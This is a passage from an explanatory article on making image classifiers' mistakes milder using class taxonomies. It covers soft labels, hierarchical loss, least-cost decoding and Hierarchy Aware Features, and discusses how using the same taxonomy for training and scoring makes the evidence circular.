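The less accurate model did better on the new data, as its milder mistakes had predicted. But the researchers chose which feature to remove. If they had removed the hierarchical one, that model would have been the one reduced to guessing. The simulation shows how the explanation could work, but tests on real pictures are needed to establish whether reliable features usually follow the taxonomy.

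The correlation across real models could also have a common cause. CLIP's training pictures are much more varied than ImageNet's, and that variety might separately lead to milder mistakes and better recognition of sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) separated natural images from renditions in subsets of LAION, a large collection of web images with text, so that a model could train without seeing the style used to test it. They trained CLIP models on these subsets and found that training examples in the same style as the test images explain much of CLIP's performance. CLIP may be good at recognising sketches largely because it has seen many of them.

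The 75 models also include successive checkpoints from the same training runs, and OpenAI's CLIP RN50 appears twice, from two software packages. Such models will have similar severity and similar accuracy on the new test sets, so they add little independent evidence.

To show that hierarchy causes robustness, researchers would need to change how well a network's features follow the taxonomy while keeping its training images and architecture the same. They would then check whether its mistakes became milder and its accuracy on unfamiliar images rose. They would also need to train a second network the same way but with a shuffled taxonomy, because almost any change to training can alter accuracy.

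Shi and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each of six networks, giving some credit to wrong classes that WordNet places near the right one. They then averaged each new layer's weights with those of an ordinary one. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed about the same, while accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by between 1 and 6 percentage points. ResNet-50 gained the most, going from 36.5% to 42.5%. Averaging two ordinary layers raised its accuracy only to 36.6%.

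This is better evidence than the correlation, because the pictures and the rest of the network stayed the same. It is still incomplete without a shuffled taxonomy as a control, because giving credit to wrong classes may help no matter which classes get it, by making the network less confident in misleading cues. The machine-built hierarchies partly test this. For ResNet-18, they raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 0.5 to 1.8 points, while WordNet raised it by 3.2, so the choice of hierarchy seems to matter. But the researchers report only accuracy for the retrained layers, so it isn't clear whether the network's mistakes became milder.

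A separate experiment did include a control. CLIP normally matches a picture to a class name. When Shi and colleagues added parent categories to the names, as in "dalmatian, which is type of a dog", CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 39.4% to 43.1%. When they chose the parents at random, it fell to 32.9%. Correct taxonomic information therefore helps, but perhaps only by clarifying the names. For instance, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a bird and the other a machine.

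### Training a network to make milder mistakes

Bertinetto and colleagues compared well-known ImageNet networks from successive years and found that accuracy had improved enormously but the severity of mistakes had barely changed. Mild and severe mistakes had become rarer at about the same rate. This is compatible with Shi and colleagues' strong correlation, because two measures can be strongly correlated even if one changes very little. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the number of errors falls by 12% and severity by less than 2%.

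Bertinetto and colleagues suspected that severity had stalled because ordinary training treats all wrong answers alike. They proposed two changes. One is to replace the usual target, which gives the right class 100% and every other class zero, with soft labels that give related classes a share:

$$y_A(C)=\frac{e^{-\beta d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta d(B,C)}}$$

Here $C$ is the right class, $A$ is any class, and $d$ is the height of their LCA divided by the height of the whole taxonomy. In the small taxonomy of 16 plants and animals used earlier, with $\beta=5$, the target for a picture of an oak is 75% oak, 14% palm, 2.7% for each flower and 0.5% for each animal. A larger $\beta$ brings the target closer to 100% oak.

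The other change is a hierarchical loss. It splits the probability of a class into a series of choices down the taxonomy, such as

$$p(\text{oak})=p(\text{plant})\times p(\text{tree}\mid\text{plant})\times p(\text{oak}\mid\text{tree})$$

The ordinary loss is $-\ln p(\text{oak})$, the sum of the negative logarithms of these three terms. The hierarchical loss multiplies each negative logarithm by a weight $e^{-\alpha h}$, where $h$ is the number of links from the top of the taxonomy, so mistakes near the top add more to the loss. If a network gives 40% to oak and 60% to palm, its ordinary loss is 0.92, the same as if the 60% went to shark. With $\alpha=0.5$, the hierarchical loss is 0.20 for palm and 0.56 for shark.

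The researchers tested both methods on tieredImageNet-H, a set of 608 ImageNet classes in a taxonomy of height 13, and on iNaturalist-19, the collection of 1,010 species. They started from a ResNet-18 that had already learned ImageNet with ordinary labels. "Distance" is again the average height over all answers:

| Training | tieredImageNet-H: errors | Severity | Distance | iNaturalist-19: errors | Severity | Distance |
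|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Hierarchical loss, weak (α = 0.2 or 0.1) | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| Hierarchical loss, strong (α = 0.5) | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| Soft labels, weak (β = 30) | 31.7% | 6.98 | 2.21 | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| Soft labels, strong (β = 5 or 10) | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

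The weak settings made mistakes slightly milder on iNaturalist-19 without reducing accuracy. The strong settings made mistakes milder still, but caused so many more of them that the distance over all pictures got worse.

With many classes, strong soft labels also leave little probability for the right one. For $\beta=5$ and 608 classes, each of the 607 wrong classes gets at least $e^{-5}$ (about 0.7%) of the right class's probability, so the right class gets at most about 20% of the total.

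Bertinetto and colleagues repeated the training with randomised hierarchies and scored each network on the random hierarchy it had learned from. The networks' mistakes were much more severe than with the real taxonomies. Some groupings are therefore harder for a network to learn than others, presumably because a grouping has to match how the pictures look. But in several settings, the randomised hierarchy gave fewer errors than the real one. The researchers speculate that a hierarchy tied to appearance stops a network from exploiting some accidental cues that raise its accuracy.

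Karthik and colleagues retrained these networks and counted their mistakes at each height in the hierarchy. Under the strong settings, the most severe mistakes were about as common as with ordinary training. Average severity fell mostly because the networks made more mild mistakes, confusing closely related classes.

Later results from Garg and colleagues are slightly more favourable. On iNaturalist-19, a network trained with soft labels at $\beta=4$ chose a species from the wrong group at the broadest level for 2.1% of pictures, compared with 2.5% for ordinary training. But it got the species wrong 75% of the time, compared with 36% for the ordinary network, so it would be a poor choice for most purposes.

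### Choosing the least costly answer

Karthik and colleagues' alternative leaves training alone. They take an ordinary network's probabilities and choose the answer with the lowest expected cost:

$$R(k)=\sum_j C_{kj}\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ and $C_{kj}$ is the height of the LCA of $k$ and $j$. Suppose a network gives 40% to shark, 35% to oak and 25% to palm. The expected cost depends on how we measure distance, and path length also allows a general answer such as "tree" to come out ahead:

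| Answer | Probability | Expected height | Expected path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.40 | 1.80 | 3.6 |
| Oak | 0.35 | 1.45 | 2.9 |
| Palm | 0.25 | 1.55 | 3.1 |
| Tree | 0.60 in total | 1.80 | 2.6 |

The most probable class is shark, the answer with the lowest expected height is oak, and the one with the shortest expected path is tree. If the picture shows an oak, the first answer is a severe mistake, the second is correct, and the third is true but vague. The same network's probabilities can therefore produce different confusion matrices, depending on the rule used to choose an answer. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) gives a general framework for finding the best answer under a given hierarchical measure.

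The least-cost rule never changes the first answer when a class has more than half of the probability. Suppose oak has a probability $p$ above 0.5, and its LCA with a rival has height $h$. Choosing the rival has an expected cost of at least $h\times p$ from the cases where the picture shows an oak. Choosing oak has an expected cost of at most $h\times(1-p)$ from the other classes under that ancestor. Classes outside the ancestor are equally far from both answers, so they don't affect the comparison. Since $p$ is larger than $1-p$, oak has the lower expected cost.

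Modern networks are often this confident, so the rule mainly reorders the lower-ranked answers. If a network is almost certain of oak, the expected cost of any other class is close to its distance from oak. The rule then ranks palm next, followed by the flowers and then the animals, regardless of the small probabilities the network gave them. Apart from the top answer, the order comes almost entirely from the taxonomy in the cost table.

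As a control, Karthik and colleagues shuffled the class names at the bottom of the taxonomy and applied the rule with the resulting misclassification costs. The rule again ranked the answers much closer to the shuffled taxonomy than the other methods did, even though that taxonomy was meaningless. A good score after using this rule therefore isn't evidence that the network has learned which classes are related.

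The least-cost rule is still useful because it barely affects accuracy and requires no retraining. But it needs reliable probabilities, which strong soft labels don't provide. On tieredImageNet-H, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 59 percentage points for soft labels with $\beta=5$, compared with 1.6 for ordinary training. Correcting the temperature reduced the soft-label gap only to 11 points. When Garg and colleagues combined the rule with soft labels at $\beta=4$, the error rate on the same dataset rose from 39% to 83%.

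The table of penalties doesn't have to come from a taxonomy either. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) criticises distance-based training for ignoring the direction of a mistake, which can matter a great deal in diagnosis. Suppose missing a cancer carries a penalty of 50 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. If a network gives 90% to benign and 10% to malignant, "benign" has an expected penalty of 5 and "malignant" only 0.9. The rule would then select "malignant" despite the network's confidence in "benign", since the guarantee about probabilities above one half holds only for distances in a tree. The resulting confusions would partly reflect the penalties that the doctors chose.

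### Changing the features themselves

Garg and colleagues object that the least-cost rule doesn't affect the model, and that ordinary training gives it no reason to learn how classes are related. Their method, Hierarchy Aware Features (HAF), adds a classifier for each level of the taxonomy during training, all using the same features. It combines four goals:

1. The classifier at the bottom learns the specific names in the ordinary way.
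2. Each classifier above it learns to match the total probability that the level below gives to each group.
3. Pictures from different broad groups must get clearly different probabilities.
4. The weights for a group, such as trees, must point in the same direction as the sum of the weights for its members.

These are some of their results on iNaturalist-19. The last column is the average distance over a network's 20 highest-ranked answers:

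| Method | Errors | Severity | Distance over 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.4% | 2.39 | 3.25 |
| Ordinary training, least-cost answers | 36.5% | 2.33 | 1.86 |
| Hierarchical loss (α = 0.1) | 41.5% | 2.41 | 2.69 |
| Soft labels (β = 30) | 41.7% | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| HAF | 36.4% | 2.28 | 2.55 |
| HAF, least-cost answers | 36.5% | 2.25 | 1.84 |

HAF made mistakes milder without making them more common, so it avoids the flaw that Karthik and colleagues found. Average severity fell by only about 5%, but the share of pictures that the network put in the wrong top-level group of the taxonomy fell by about a fifth, from 2.5% to 2.0%. The reduction in that share on CIFAR-100 was similar. On tieredImageNet-H, however, severity hardly changed (7.05 to 7.03).

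The table also shows how much these comparisons depend on the details of training. Bertinetto and colleagues had found that weak soft labels matched the accuracy of ordinary training on iNaturalist-19. With a different training procedure, the error rate fell from 44% to 36% for ordinary training, but only to 42% for soft labels.

More recent methods have the same goal. *When Labels Have Structure* (2026) proposes a hierarchical loss that gives the network a training signal at every level of the hierarchy, and reports better results than both of Bertinetto and colleagues' methods. *H²EDL* (2026) tests a network on photographs of aircraft. When the network gets the aircraft model wrong, it still names the right manufacturer 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for ordinary training at practically the same accuracy. Because the error rates are so close, extra mild mistakes can't explain much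 of the difference.

### When the taxonomy is both the lesson and the test

For someone who wants fewer harmful mistakes, it makes no difference where a network's hierarchy came from. For someone who wants to know whether the network discovered a hierarchy in its data, it matters a great deal. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the result is if the network did so:

$$\frac{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{learned the hierarchy from its data})}{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{did not})}$$

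With the least-cost rule, this ratio is close to 1 for the order of the lower-ranked answers, because that order would follow the taxonomy either way. Training on the taxonomy also raises the denominator, though less completely. The network in *H²EDL* was trained on which manufacturer makes each aircraft, so its 46.2% shows that this training had an effect. The 38.9% from ordinary training is more relevant to what a network learns by itself, although aircraft from one manufacturer may simply look alike. The single-cell models had the same problem as *H²EDL*, because they trained on distances in the Cell Ontology and then scored well on those distances.

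The same problem arises when looking inside the network. HAF directly forces the weights of related classes to align, so finding a taxonomy in those weights would be no surprise. Its separate results on CIFAR-100 suggest that this step produced most of the reduction in mistake severity. Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues (2023) also found in *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* that adding a taxonomy to the training labels changed a network's internal features as well as its mistakes.

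A taxonomy can also enter training less visibly. Bertinetto and colleagues point out that training on soft labels resembles training a small network on a larger one's output probabilities. If the large network confuses oaks with palms, the small one learns to do so too. The small network's confusions are then partly copied from the large one's, so the two sets of confusions shouldn't count as independent evidence.

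Researchers can still design informative tests for such models. They could use the taxonomy when training on plants, use ordinary labels when training on animals, and then measure severity only on mistakes between animals. Any improvement would have to come from something more general than the relations the network had been taught. They could also use one source of similarity for training and another for testing. Perotti and colleagues' method allows this because it can measure similarity with word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how people use words) instead of a taxonomy. Testing the resulting model against WordNet would be less circular, but still not independent, because the way people use words reflects many of the same categories.
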